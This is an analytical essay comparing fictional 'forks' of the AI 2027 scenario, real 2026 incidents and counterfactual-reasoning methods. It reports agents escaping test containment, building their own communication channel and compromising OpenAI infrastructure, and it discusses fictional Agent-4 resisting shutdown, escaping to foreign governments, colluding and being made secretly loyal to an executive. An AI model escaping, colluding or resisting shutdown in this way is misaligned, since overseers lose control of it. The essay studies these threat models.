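The first three rows are based on Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us*, and the last on Mint's *Rogue Chinese bots*. One of the researchers who discovered the Tencent agents roughly defined rogue behaviour as acting outside the bounds of a task. Ånestrand's definition is much narrower: his rogue AIs must copy themselves and run without human oversight or control. They find and pay for their own computers, although governments track down and shut off many of these AIs.

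All four incidents happened during tests or evaluations that the organisation running them could end. The AIs didn't have to earn money or find computers to run on. According to *AI Agents Already Escaped Their Cages* (Coleman, 2026), a personal newsletter, a lawsuit by California's attorney general alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If the newsletter's summary is accurate, most of those cases happened under the same conditions. Eighty such cases are serious, but they aren't the start of a population of 100,000.

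The boundary could become less clear. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said in a speech quoted in Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* that the agents also took over a large part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges only that they compromised parts of its research infrastructure. An AI that controlled its developer's computers wouldn't need to rent any, and it might be harder to switch off.

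### What the incidents say about the plots

The July incident is relevant to some of the forks' claims about what would follow, though it matches none of their dates. In the Slowdown ending, OpenBrain stops Agent-4's copies from coordinating by locking their shared memory. The real agents were much weaker than Agent-4 and worked in separate environments, yet they set up their own communication channel. This supports Wei Dai's complaint that Agent-4 gives up too easily. It also counts against the alignment tests in Veld's fork, which rely on keeping copies apart. However, a government that expected collusion would presumably isolate the copies better than OpenAI isolated its agents.

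Nobody detects the theft of Agent-4 in Veld's fork, whereas people discover its escape at once in Ånestrand's. Transformer found that people took at least several days, and sometimes weeks or months, to detect the unwanted behaviour in each case it compared. That fits Veld's version better, though the governments in Ånestrand's have had more practice.

He may also have been wrong about where the danger would start. In his fork, the trouble begins when members of the public launch an open model, but the 2026 incidents began inside companies and testing institutes, with no malicious person involved. Agent-2 leaks later in the fork because the government uses it for hacking and loses control of it, and this now looks like the more realistic part of his story.

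Experts disagreed about the attack's significance. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra called it a major warning shot, and perhaps the last. In Loughborough University's *AI models ‘escaping’ test lab isn’t evidence of rogue AI*, the security researcher Oli Buckley rejected the talk of rogue AI. Both can be right, because a system optimizing only to pass its test can still expose how poorly its developer contains it.

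### How close the race was

In the AI Futures Project's multi-company fork, two American rivals are a month behind OpenBrain at the start of 2027, and DeepCent is more than six months behind. Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in February 2026 that the leading American company was zero to two months ahead, compared with three to nine months in AI 2027.

This matches Veld's premise but is a weak test of it, because he based the premise on the state of the race in January 2026 and the two graders had helped him with the story. It would be stronger evidence if the companies were still this close once AI had greatly accelerated their research, and Veld expects OpenBrain to pull ahead at that point.

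The evidence on DeepCent's position is mixed. Kimi K3, an open Chinese model, reached first place on a web development leaderboard in July 2026, but the State of AI Report notes that it led on one kind of task, not overall. Released models are also an incomplete guide to Veld's gaps, which are between what companies have internally. For example, the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was an internal OpenAI prototype that customers had never used.

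### AI 2027 ran fast, and so do its forks

Lifland and Kokotajlo also graded AI 2027 itself. For each measurable prediction about 2025, they calculated the actual pace of progress as a percentage of the scenario's pace, so 100% means exactly on schedule. When they combined the scores by category, the result was about 65%. Most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule, including the prediction that agents would be impressive but unreliable.

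The result depends on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, and counting every prediction equally raises the mean to 75% and the median to 84%. That suggests computing power grew closer to schedule than the rest, which counts against Yitz's fork, where computing power falls behind. The graders prefer the lower figure because they are less sure what a given amount of computing power can achieve than how much of it there will be. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, fell short of the 85% that AI 2027 had expected by mid-2025.

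The grade may be too harsh on research, because a mistake about the starting point is counted as slow progress. In a reply on its blog, the AI Futures Project explained that it had overestimated how much AI was already helping researchers in early 2025, because METR had not yet published a study in which AI tools slowed programmers down. By the end of the year, the project's estimate had only reached the level it had originally assumed for the start.

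A reader of the grading complained that nobody can score a claim that a model is aligned "until something goes properly wrong". The complaint applies to Kastner's fork, which assumes that alignment works, and to Veld's, which assumes that alignment is slightly easier. Benchmark scores can't show whether either assumption is correct.

At 65% of the scenario's pace, the takeoff that AI 2027 places in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected computing power and staff to grow more slowly, which would move the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Forks that keep AI 2027's dates have the same error. The table adjusts their dates to the 65% pace, counting from April 2025, but doesn't include the expected slowdown.

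| Event | Date in the fork | Date at 65% of the pace |
|---|---|---|
| An open model starts the first wave of rogue AIs (Ånestrand) | June 2026 | January 2027 |
| 100,000 rogue AIs (Ånestrand) | November 2026 | September 2027 |
| The chief executive tampers with OpenBrain's AIs (Kastner) | August 2027 | November 2028 |
| Chinese hackers steal Agent-4 with its help (Veld) | October 2027 | February 2029 |
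| Robots kill people (Shanzson) | Early 2028 | Summer 2029 |

These dates are rough because the grade covers only 2025. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that contributed more cautious estimates to AI 2027, noted that Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their forecasts to later dates during 2025 and then to earlier ones in the first quarter of 2026.

Veld argues that his story would unfold much the same way in 2030 or 2035, because it depends more on the speed of takeoff than on the year. That is reasonable for the AIs' behaviour, but a slower pace lengthens the takeoff as well as delaying it. Lifland's median for the takeoff was about two years, which would give a rival one month behind more time to catch up before the gap became decisive.

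The political events are harder to postpone, because the dates of American elections are fixed. If the chief executive in Kastner's fork doesn't tamper with the AIs until November 2028, the AIs can't spend that year helping his ally win the presidency. In Veld's fork, the President would have to decide within weeks of taking office whether to shut down Agent-4. In Shanzson's fork, a new president ends the race in January 2029, but the disasters that turn people against AI would now come after the inauguration.

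## Which assumptions the forks changed and which they kept

Four of the five main forks copy much of AI 2027, including its dates, so like the original they tend to predict events earlier than they happen. The table shows what each author changed, what analysis supports the story, and how it ends.

| Author and tie to the AI Futures Project | Published | Branch point | Changed assumption | Further changes acknowledged | Supporting analysis | Ending |
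|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yitz; no known tie | 6 April 2025 | Mid-2025 | A crash, a war and protests interrupt the build-up | None | None | An AI winter and hopes of a treaty |
| Ånestrand; reviewed a draft of AI 2027 | 30 May 2025 | Mid-2026 | AIs copy themselves outside human control | None | Six analyses, including a forecast of how many rogue AIs there would be | Two "half-worlds" under a treaty |
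| Kastner; MATS fellow | 21 October 2025 | July 2027 | Alignment works in time | AIs' goals are hard to check; the chief executive is hungry for power | Forethought's report on coups | The chief executive rules from behind the President |
| Veld; MATS fellow | Early 2026 | January 2027 | OpenBrain has close American rivals, and Agent-4 resists shutdown | Easier alignment, a more competent government, more persuasive AIs | A commentary on four lessons from the story | Three AIs divide up space |
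| Shanzson; no known tie | Undated | Early 2028, in the Race ending | Visible disasters force governments to act | None | A short argument about bioweapons | The United States and China agree to a pause |

The forks may change more assumptions than their authors acknowledge. Yitz calls his divergence mainly political, but his story also depends on copies of the Chinese AI thinking alike. Shanzson has China slow down a little in 2027 to keep control of its AI. Veld's list of changes is the longest, probably because he looked hardest for them.

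### What the authors changed

Only Yitz starts from shocks outside the AI industry. The forum post *AI 2027 versus World War 2027* sketches a larger outside shock, in which a war over Taiwan joins the wars over Ukraine and Iran. A struggling AI company causes the pandemic in Shanzson's timeline, so that shock comes from inside the industry. Shanzson included it because he thinks somebody inside an AI company is much more likely to make a bioweapon than an AI plotting in secret is, and would do it much earlier.

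Ånestrand is the only author whose fork starts with AI spreading beyond its makers. In Veld's fork, Agent-4 also spreads, but only because it fears that OpenBrain will shut it down.

Only Veld adds companies at the front of the race. Gatlen argues for this change by pointing to an inconsistency in AI 2027. If small leads grow as fast as the AI Futures Project claims, DeepCent should fall as far behind as companies like Anthropic and DeepMind, which hardly figure in the story. The theft of Agent-2 partly explains why it doesn't. But the theft doesn't undermine Gatlen's other arguments, that American rivals could study OpenBrain's released models and hire its staff, and that Google, Meta and Elon Musk have too much political influence for the government to favour one company over them.

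Three authors change how the AI behaves. In AI 2027, Agent-4 plots patiently and submits when OpenBrain catches it. Veld's Agent-4 fights back, Shanzson's robots kill people openly, and Kastner's Agent-4 faithfully serves one man. Kastner is the only one to change who commands the AI. He notes in the AI Futures Project's fork that a head of state or a small group could also seize power with the AI's help.

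Government action and bargains between states or AIs are nearly always consequences of some other change. Shanzson's governments act because robots have killed people, and Veld's act because of a leaked memo and four deaths in a hospital. Veld also assumes a somewhat more competent government as a minor change, whereas Plan A starts from a wiser government. None of the five forks starts from a different bargain. Gatlen's lottery between two AIs would be a suitable starting point, but Gatlen didn't turn it into a story.

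### What the authors left alone

In Yitz's fork the takeoff never starts, and in the other four it is about as fast as in AI 2027. None of the five has a takeoff that lasts five or ten years, which is surprising because Veld thinks his story depends more on the speed of takeoff than on the year.

Kastner kept the original speed "for concreteness" and expects the main dynamics to carry over to other speeds. That is doubtful for the crucial step in his story, the chief executive's tampering with the AIs in August 2027. He can do it because the company is in chaos. Its teams hardly talk to each other, and nobody has improved security, for fear of slowing progress. A takeoff lasting several years would give him more time to prepare, but also give engineers and auditors more time to notice.

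The forks hardly change the technical route to superhuman AI. In Veld's fork, Elaris keeps its AI's reasoning readable for a few months, then stops because it is falling behind. Shanzson's fork goes a little further, with the Chinese government spending billions on kinds of AI that are easier to control and having one by 2029. But he doesn't say how this AI works, and it makes little difference to the plot, since China still needs American vaccines.

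Four of the forks keep 2027 as the decisive year, although the base scenario's authors expected the main events later. Kokotajlo's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives forecasts for an "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. In the base scenario, Agent-3 reaches roughly this level in March 2027. Veld kept that date in his fork around the start of 2026, when the median forecasts of his mentors Kokotajlo and Lifland were late 2029 and early 2032, more than two years and almost five years later. By April their medians had moved to mid-2028 and mid-2030, partly because coding agents had improved faster than expected.

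Countries other than the United States and China play a larger role in some forks than in AI 2027, but none of them builds a leading AI. In Yitz's story, the European Union says it will release a competitor "any year now". In Shanzson's, Australia bans OpenBrain's models, which costs American companies a lot of money but doesn't stop them. Veld gives other countries the largest role. More than a dozen of them run Agent-4 and Iran attacks a data centre, but all of them depend on an AI that somebody else built. Even Plan A includes other countries mainly as observers. Scott Alexander writes in *Introducing Plan A* that their participation isn't strictly necessary but is "a nice gesture".

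Scenarios written from scratch have changed several of these assumptions. CFG, a European think tank, arranged a set of such scenarios by how fast AI progresses and how concentrated its development is. In one, The Plateau, a shortage of data holds AI back, American investment stalls, and Europe builds on open-source models. By 2027 the most important advances are in small, cheap models that run locally and suit particular languages and communities.

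The forks also inherit an assumption about the AIs' goals. In AI 2027, the AIs come to value things that are useful for almost any purpose, such as power and resources, for their own sake. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland explains that the team forced itself to choose a specific goal, although any specific choice would probably be wrong. He recalls that the team gave this one a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%.

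Veld is vague about Agent-4's goals, but they must be broadly similar to those in AI 2027, because Agent-4 is content to leave Earth in return for a share of space. An AI that wanted something only people could provide, such as constant praise, would have less reason to accept that deal. Few texts based on AI 2027 change the AI's goals. One that does is *AI 202X*, a branching outline in which OpenBrain's AI has its own idea of how to help people.

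### Why they chose these changes

The authors say fairly little about why they chose their assumptions, so readers have to infer some of the reasons. Yitz wanted to show that AI 2027's outcome wasn't inevitable. His story opens with a trade war, and he posted it four days after the United States announced sweeping tariffs. The tariffs probably gave him the idea for the trade war, though he doesn't say so.

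Veld says he added rivals to the AI Futures Project's fork because several companies were competing for the lead at the start of 2026. He also had Agent-4 resist, which repairs a weakness that Wei Dai had pointed out and Kokotajlo had admitted. Veld says only that resistance seemed plausible, but Kokotajlo worked closely on the story, so Wei Dai's objection probably influenced the choice.

Neither ending of AI 2027 has one person in charge. Kastner wrote about a single ruler partly "out of completeness", and he drew the mechanism from existing research on coups.

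Ånestrand hoped to start a debate about rogue AI, and his six analyses suggest a strong research interest in the subject. His plan in *What if Agent-4 breaks out?* was also convenient, because it let him reuse most of AI 2027's plot until Agent-4 escaped.

Convenience may also explain why nobody wrote a slow takeoff. The MATS project description asks fellows to change "important variables", and takeoff speed is clearly one of them. But AI 2027 describes how capable each system is and when it arrives. An author can add a rival company or a disloyal chief executive and reuse most of those details, but would have to work them out again to slow the takeoff.

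Where each author branches off may reflect how much they trust the base scenario. The AI Futures Project starts its tabletop exercises in April 2027 because it considers this the last part of the story that comes close to a robust prediction. After that, it expects governments to consider extreme measures. Kastner branches off after April 2027, and most of the upheaval in Veld's fork also comes later. Yitz and Ånestrand disagree with the part the project trusts most. Their independence from the project does not by itself explain this, since Shanzson is also an outsider and branches off last.

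### Why so many of the stories end in a treaty

All five forks end with an agreement between the United States and China, or the hope of one. In Veld's and Ånestrand's, superhuman AIs also take part in the settlement, as they do in both endings of AI 2027. Kastner's comes close to this, since China and its superintelligence want to divide Earth and space, and their diplomats negotiate with the chief executive. In Yitz's and Shanzson's, only humans make treaties. Yitz's world has no superhuman AI, but Shanzson's does, and he doesn't explain why it would accept a pause.

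There are good reasons for such endings. Two AIs may both prefer a deal to a war, but either might break the deal once it was strong enough to win alone. They therefore need something stronger than both of them to enforce it. Veld compares this to people who accept a government so that their neighbours can't rob them. The argument applies whether the AIs belong to rival companies or rival countries, or have escaped onto the internet, as long as each can do serious damage and the balance of power is likely to shift. Forks with different assumptions could therefore reach similar endings independently.

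But the forks weren't independent. Veld and Ånestrand both use the name Consensus-1, and Veld says he "stole" the idea from AI 2027. Of the two MATS authors, Kastner helped conceive Veld's fork, and Veld commented on Kastner's. Plan A also leaves AIs with different values to settle their conflicts by bargaining, but it comes from the same project as AI 2027, so it isn't independent evidence either.

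The four older stories that Ånestrand compared provide a rough check because they predate AI 2027. In his summaries, none ends in a treaty between AIs. That suggests the forks took the idea from AI 2027, but it isn't conclusive, because three of the four stories are about a single powerful AI with no equal to bargain with. Gatlen's response is more informative because it accepts most of AI 2027's technical story and still concludes that the AIs would struggle to make such a deal. The base scenario therefore doesn't force an author to end with one.

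Rivals in these situations probably do need an enforcer, but the particular solution, a new AI that they design together, looks borrowed. Even with this similarity, the outcomes for people can differ greatly. In the Race ending, Consensus-1 kills almost everyone, while in Veld's fork it protects humanity's quarter of space.

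## What forking an existing scenario gains and costs as a method

Forking a scenario takes less work than writing one from scratch. Yitz posted a fork three days after AI 2027 appeared, whereas CFG, which built its own scenarios, worked on them from August 2024 to April 2025 and consulted 20 experts. Readers of a fork already know what OpenBrain is and how far behind DeepCent is, so the author can start with what changes. If the author changes only one thing, readers can also compare its effects with the original month by month.

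Veld kept AI 2027's dates for this comparison. The year 2027 wasn't his median forecast, but he thought that changing too many variables at once would muddy the analysis. He still changed five things, counting his three smaller changes, so it is already somewhat hard to tell what each one contributes, though changing the dates too would have made it harder. Each change could be included or left out, which gives 2⁵ = 32 combinations, and AI 2027 and the fork cover only two of them. To find out what the rival companies contribute, somebody would have to write a version with the rivals but without the other four changes.

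Keeping the dates does little harm if, as Veld claims, the same dynamics would appear in 2030 or 2035. Max Harms gives a reason to doubt this in notes for MIRI, recalling that Kokotajlo said on a podcast that he was much more hopeful about superintelligence if it came after 2030. Harms agrees. If they are right, the year affects how likely a good ending is. Veld's claim could still hold in a weaker form, in which AIs bargain and governments panic in much the same way in 2035, but humans have better odds.

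### One run, with the author choosing the events

Veld calls his two main changes "independent variables", a term from experiments. An experimenter changes a condition and observes what happens, usually many times, while a fork's author makes up a single outcome.

Writing only one fork is a problem because stories that share a starting point and assumptions can still end very differently. The AI Futures Project had run its tabletop exercise over 30 times by March 2026, always from the same situation in April 2027. In some games the AI follows human intentions, and in others it is misaligned. Some games include an invasion of Taiwan, and a few escalate to a third world war.

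Suppose AIs take over in 40% of the ways a scenario could continue, and a new safety measure would reduce this to 20%. Someone randomly picks one continuation without the measure and one with it. There is a 32% chance (0.4 × 0.8) that AIs take over only in the story without the measure. There is a 56% chance that both stories end the same way, so the measure seems to make no difference. In the remaining 12% of cases, AIs take over only in the story with the measure, so the measure looks harmful.

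Authors don't pick endings at random, but always choosing the likelier ending would work no better. Humans would stay in control in both stories, so comparing them would show no effect from the measure.

Authors also choose events for other reasons. Veld let his AIs' deal hold largely because that version was easier to work out, a reason that is understandable but unrelated to whether the deal would hold.

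### Rules from counterfactual history

Historians face the same difficulty when they ask what would have happened if some past event had gone differently. *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis* (Levy, 2015) summarises the complaint of the historian E. H. Carr, who dismissed such questions as parlour games. Carr thought people choose the turning points arbitrarily, speculate about what follows, and arrive at conclusions they already favoured. *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (Tetlock and Belkin, 1996) proposes six criteria for judging these arguments, two of which are particularly useful for forks.

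The minimal-rewrite rule is to alter as few well-established facts as possible. Levy gives Al Gore's election in 2000 as a good example, since changing a few ballots in Florida would have been enough. A democratic Soviet Union in 1945 is a bad example because whatever made the country democratic would have changed so much else that nobody could attribute the absence of a Cold War to democracy alone.

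By this standard, the Slowdown ending begins very well, because only two committee members vote differently. Kastner's assumption that alignment works by mid-2027 is closer to the example of the democratic Soviet Union. For example, researchers might succeed because they have better tools for examining AIs, but those tools would probably also help them detect the secret loyalties his plot depends on.

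How a change comes about can therefore matter as much as the change itself. Virmajoki (2020), in *Squeezing Water out of Stones*, gives the example of a breakfast without oatmeal. If there had been no oatmeal because nobody had gone shopping, there would probably have been no bread either, but if the children had eaten the oatmeal, there would still have been bread. Virmajoki recommends imagining that the oatmeal is simply missing, without asking for the most likely cause. That works for breakfast, but a fork has to cover the months after the change, when the cause may still be operating.

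The rule also works differently for scenarios about the future, because historians compare an invented course of events with a real one, whereas AI 2027 is itself a guess. Staying close to it makes effects easier to trace but doesn't make a fork more likely. When Veld added strong rivals, he moved away from AI 2027 and closer to the actual race in early 2026.

Virmajoki also argues that the rule isn't universal, because a far-fetched change can still reveal a real cause. In practice, though, there may be no similar cases to compare it with. A fork with a ten-year takeoff would rewrite much of AI 2027, and the effects of the change would be harder to trace, but it could still be worth writing.

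Cotenability means that the assumptions connecting a change to its result must be compatible with one another and with the change. In the standard example, which Levy retells, the economic historian Robert Fogel tried to work out how America would have grown without railways. Fogel assumed that other inventions, including the car, would have replaced railways. The philosopher Jon Elster objected that a country with the technology to build cars could also have built railways.

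Veld's fork has a milder version of this problem. Leaks of ideas between companies are one reason to expect a close race, but they should also help the rivals keep up in summer 2027, when OpenBrain pulls ahead. Veld partly explains the gap by having Elaris sacrifice speed to keep its AI's reasoning readable and NeuroMorph move computing power into safety. But NeuroMorph's AI reasons in neuralese, as OpenBrain's does, and NeuroMorph has strong reasons to copy OpenBrain, so it should probably stay closer than it does. The problem is more serious in Ånestrand's fork, which keeps OpenBrain's timetable while adding a pandemic and more than a million rogue AIs to the world that the timetable depends on.

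Levy adds that an event prevented once may still happen later. After a Vietcong attack on the American base at Pleiku in 1965 led the United States to escalate the war, the national security adviser McGeorge Bundy remarked that "Pleikus are like streetcars", meaning that another would soon come along. This point supports Ånestrand, because if one developer had decided not to release its model in mid-2026, another would probably have released a similar one before long. It is also a reason not to end a story as soon as the danger has passed, which is why Kokotajlo wanted to know what happens in Yitz's 2028 and 2029.

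Later events in a fork also deserve less trust than early ones. If an author has a 90% chance of choosing the right development at each step, the chance of having chosen correctly every time is 35% after ten steps and 12% after twenty. Levy therefore prefers short-term counterfactuals and warns that even well-understood steps can produce unpredictable results when many of them interact. In Veld's fork, the theft of Agent-4 comes nine months after the branch point and the world government led by the United States comes decades later, so the theft is much better supported.

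These rules can't replace a theory of how governments and superhuman AIs behave. Levy notes that international relations has few well-established laws, and there is even less to go on for a takeoff. Tetlock and Belkin found it disturbing that every school of thought could produce counterfactuals that suited its views. Virmajoki is less worried and suggests mapping the possible histories that each theory allows. For forks, this could mean comparing what two authors who disagree about alignment write from the same branch point and changed assumption. None of the five main forks has a counterpart of this kind.

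### How a story with a 1.5% chance can be useful

Suppose a reader thinks the inherited world has a 10% chance of coming about, the changed assumption has a 30% chance in that world, and the ending has a 50% chance if both are true. The whole story then has a probability of 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 1.5%. That is very low for a forecast, but to judge the fork's value the reader also needs to know how likely the ending would be in the same world without the changed assumption.

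| Chance of the ending without the assumption | Chance with it | Effect of the assumption | Chance of the whole story |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | Raises it by 30 points | 1.5% |
| 50% | 50% | None | 1.5% |
| 80% | 50% | Lowers it by 30 points | 1.5% |

The story is equally unlikely in every row, but its lesson differs from row to row. Suppose the ending is a dictatorship and the changed assumption is that a chief executive makes the AIs secretly loyal to himself. With the figures in the top row, the chance of a dictatorship in the inherited world is 0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 20%, or 29%. A government could reduce that to 20% by reliably preventing secret loyalties, whether or not it believed the rest of the story would come true.

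This calculation applies only to the inherited world, which has a 10% chance, so Veld's claim about 2030 and 2035 is important. If the assumption had the same effect in other futures, and all these futures together had a 40% chance, the lesson would be four times as likely to matter. The exact story would still have a probability of 1.5%.

A single fork describes one way things could go if its assumption is true. It doesn't provide the numbers in the table, so the reader has to estimate how often things would go that way with and without the assumption. Betting on individual steps could help. The AI Futures Project found that most of the bets people offered it were in effect about whether there would be an intelligence explosion in 2027 or 2028, so it asked for conditional bets on what would happen if there were one.

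Good storytelling can make all this harder to judge. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported that people often think a story is likelier when it has more detail, although extra detail can never raise its probability. In one experiment, one group of forecasters estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off relations, and another estimated the chance of both that break and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The second group gave higher estimates.

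A fork adds details to an already very detailed story. Harms, writing for MIRI, called AI 2027 "unrealistically smooth" but saw that adding particular shocks wouldn't make it a better forecast, because each one is unlikely.

Reading several stories may partly correct for this effect. According to Levy, people who consider how the past could have gone differently become somewhat less inclined to see what happened as inevitable. Reading Yitz's fork after AI 2027 might help in a similar way, as Yitz intended. But this works only for the parts of the story that differ. If every version contains a takeoff lasting about a year, readers could become more confident in such a takeoff.

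### When the base scenario is wrong

Most of the forks inherit AI 2027's dates, along with any mistakes in the forecasts behind them. Peter Johnson, a LessWrong user, criticised one of the project's two timelines models, which extrapolates the length of tasks AIs can do. The model allows each doubling in length to take less time than the one before. According to the AI Futures Project, Johnson objected that this acceleration is so strong that the starting point hardly matters, and that even "a sloth with an abacus" would lead to AGI within a few years.

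A simplified version shows how this can happen. Suppose the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last. Ten doublings then take 39 months, 22 take 54 months, and even infinitely many take only 60 months. So if today's AIs could only do tasks about 4,000 times shorter (12 doublings), they would reach the same level just 15 months later. With a constant doubling time of six months, the delay would be six years.

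The AI Futures Project admitted that it had built the acceleration into the model in a "quick-and-dirty" way that doesn't work for every starting point. It still thought such a trend was a real possibility and fitted recent data, and said that neither the data nor the theory behind the trend would apply to a sloth. It had also relied more on its other model, which is much less sensitive to this problem. This is a fair answer about the sloth, but if a model's date depends so little on how capable AIs are now, it mainly reflects how much acceleration the modelers assumed. The project agreed to make the influence of that assumption clearer.

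A wrong date does limited damage to a fork. In the example above, it lowers the 10% chance of the inherited world but may not change the effect of the altered assumption. A mistake about takeoff speed is more serious because it can change that effect. Veld's one-month gap, for instance, would matter much less in a slow takeoff.

The blogger Steve Newman raised an objection of this kind. AI 2027's takeoff forecast fits about a hundred years of ordinary research into roughly a year, which requires nearly every part of the work to speed up enormously. If even 5% of the work continued at the old speed, research could go at most 20 times faster and the hundred years would take at least five. The AI Futures Project endorsed Ryan Greenblatt's reply that once AIs are better than the best humans at every research task, no task has to continue at human speed. Greenblatt accepted that a shortage of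 computing power could still be very important unless the AIs learned to use computing power far more efficiently. He thought this plausible because the best employees already seem to use it perhaps ten times as well as typical ones. But this extrapolates well beyond human ability, and all the forks with a takeoff depend on a similar extrapolation.

Forks set in 2027 take the year from AI 2027, so they add no evidence about the date, even though they can look like separate forecasts. Their writers may also anchor, which means staying too close to a number they have already seen. Ånestrand seems to have done this with OpenBrain's approval rating, which hardly moves after a wave of rogue AIs. Someone estimating it without seeing the original figure would probably have chosen a much lower one.

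### What two critics did without writing a fork

A critic can raise any number of objections without having to fit them together. In his notes for MIRI, Harms goes through AI 2027 month by month. He fully agrees with the events of mid-2025 and late 2026. He expects Agent-3 to be in use around June 2027, not March, and doubts that China would waste spies on stealing Agent-2's weights when it could steal the algorithms. He thinks companies will keep releasing their best models because they need investors and staff. He also thinks there is a decent chance of at least a blockade of Taiwan by August.

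Readers can pinpoint Harms's disagreements with AI 2027 more easily than they could in a fork, but he doesn't show what would happen if he were right about all of them. A blockade, slower research and a closer race would affect one another, yet in his version humans still lose control in 2028, only slightly later than in AI 2027.

One of Harms's remarks shows how a fork can develop an idea in more detail. He expected Agent-4 to have read AI 2027 and to escape as a precaution, because the story shows how easily a committee could shut it down. In his notes for MIRI, he suggested that countries such as India, Russia and Saudi Arabia would happily host it in return for its help. In Veld's fork, published the following year, Agent-4 makes this kind of offer to several dozen governments, and India and Russia are among those that accept. Harms needed only a few sentences for the idea, but Veld had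 to work out what the United States would offer instead, how Agent-4 would make itself useful, and why there was no world war.

In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025) accepts the scenario's technology for the sake of argument but disputes the assumption that the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences hardly improve. The scenario includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if medicine is that advanced, a secret biological attack in 2030 shouldn't be able to kill nearly everyone.

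Buterin estimates that cleaner air might reduce transmission of airborne diseases fourfold, immediate warnings to infected people threefold, and simple ways to strengthen the immune system 1.5-fold. Together these would reduce transmission 18-fold, which he thinks would stop even measles from spreading. He also expects AI to find software bugs before attackers can use them, and wants people to have their own AIs to protect them from manipulation. The defences needn't be perfect, because a high chance of partial failure might deter an AI from attacking.

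Buterin names three conditions for this. The AI must not already control physical security everywhere, be able to hack all the defences at once, or have convinced people that they don't need any. In the Race ending these conditions probably fail well before 2030, since both governments have given their AIs large military roles by 2028. Buterin says the outcome depends on choices over the next few years and concedes that some of his measures would be unrealistic on a short timeline. Anyone writing a fork would have to decide who installs the air filters and whether they are ready in time.

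Shanzson's fork came out of an exchange between Buterin and Kokotajlo, but it doesn't really test this argument. In the fork, a company's virus infects millions of people within days in late 2028, so the defences Buterin describes are either missing or useless. Nobody seems to have written a version in which those defences work.

### Scenarios built from a list of parameters

CFG started by identifying 25 parameters that might influence major decisions about AI, then reduced them to nine that were as independent of one another as possible. Each could be true or false, which gives 2⁹ = 512 combinations. CFG removed the combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest into about ten scenarios.

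The table compares the forks' changes with the nearest parameters on this list. Upstream causes affect AI mainly through other parameters, so CFG didn't count them among its nine.

| Fork | Nearest CFG parameter | Among the nine? |
|---|---|---|
| Yitz | Economic crisis, disruption of Taiwan's chip supply, public backlash | No, all upstream |
| Ånestrand | Powerful models that anyone can download | Yes |
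| Kastner | An alignment method that keeps working as AIs improve | Yes |
| Veld | A clear front-runner | Yes |
| Shanzson | An international safety agreement, for the pause in 2029 | Yes |

Listing a scenario's parameters, as CFG did, makes gaps easier to notice. Fork writers pick whatever interests them, and none of the five forks has a slow takeoff. CFG had to consider slow progress because automated AI research was one of its nine parameters, and half of all combinations leave it out.

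But true-or-false parameters are coarse. CFG defines a clear front-runner as a developer with a lead of at least a year. OpenBrain leads by three to nine months in AI 2027 and by one month in Veld's fork. Veld's whole plot follows from that difference, but the parameter is false in both scenarios.

Readers can also infer little about what is likely from the choice of scenarios. CFG deliberately gave no probabilities. It also left out futures in which powerful open models exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale, because it considered misuse more relevant to policymakers, not because it thought such futures unlikely. A reader who counted the scenarios with serious misuse would therefore overestimate the risk.

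CFG's method partly resembles forking. Some of its scenarios share an opening and then split at a distinctive event, so they are effectively forks of one another. CFG also used AI 2027's projections of computing power as a guide to upper limits, and Kokotajlo and Lifland were among its experts. Agreement between the two projects may therefore reflect the same people's opinions.

### Playing the scenario instead of writing it

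Someone writing a fork knows what both Agent-4 and the President are planning. In a tabletop exercise, no single person controls every character, so players have to guess each other's plans and can surprise each other. The AI Futures Project's version takes four hours and involves 8 to 14 people, who have included researchers from leading AI companies, congressional staff and journalists. It starts when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen its weights.

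The exercises inherit AI 2027's assumptions up to April 2027, so they can't correct its timeline. Their results are also hard to use as evidence. In his notes for MIRI, Harms encouraged Kokotajlo to compile statistics on how the games end, but the project's description gives only vague frequencies ("sometimes", "in a few cases"). Even exact counts would leave a lot of uncertainty. If three of 30 games ended in a world war, the estimated chance would be 10%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2% to 27%.

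A group could test a fork by playing some games from AI 2027's starting point and others with the changed assumption. To reliably detect a fall from 40% to 20% in the share of games ending in AI takeover, it would need about 80 games of each kind, or roughly 7,000 person-hours in total. With only a dozen of each, the group could detect only very large effects, though the games might reveal moves that the fork's author had missed.

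Moves can go unnoticed in games too. Wei Dai, a reader with a good objection, suggested moves for Agent-4 that had not come up in exercises with hundreds of players. One was to let a competitor steal its weights, and much of Veld's fork depends on that move.
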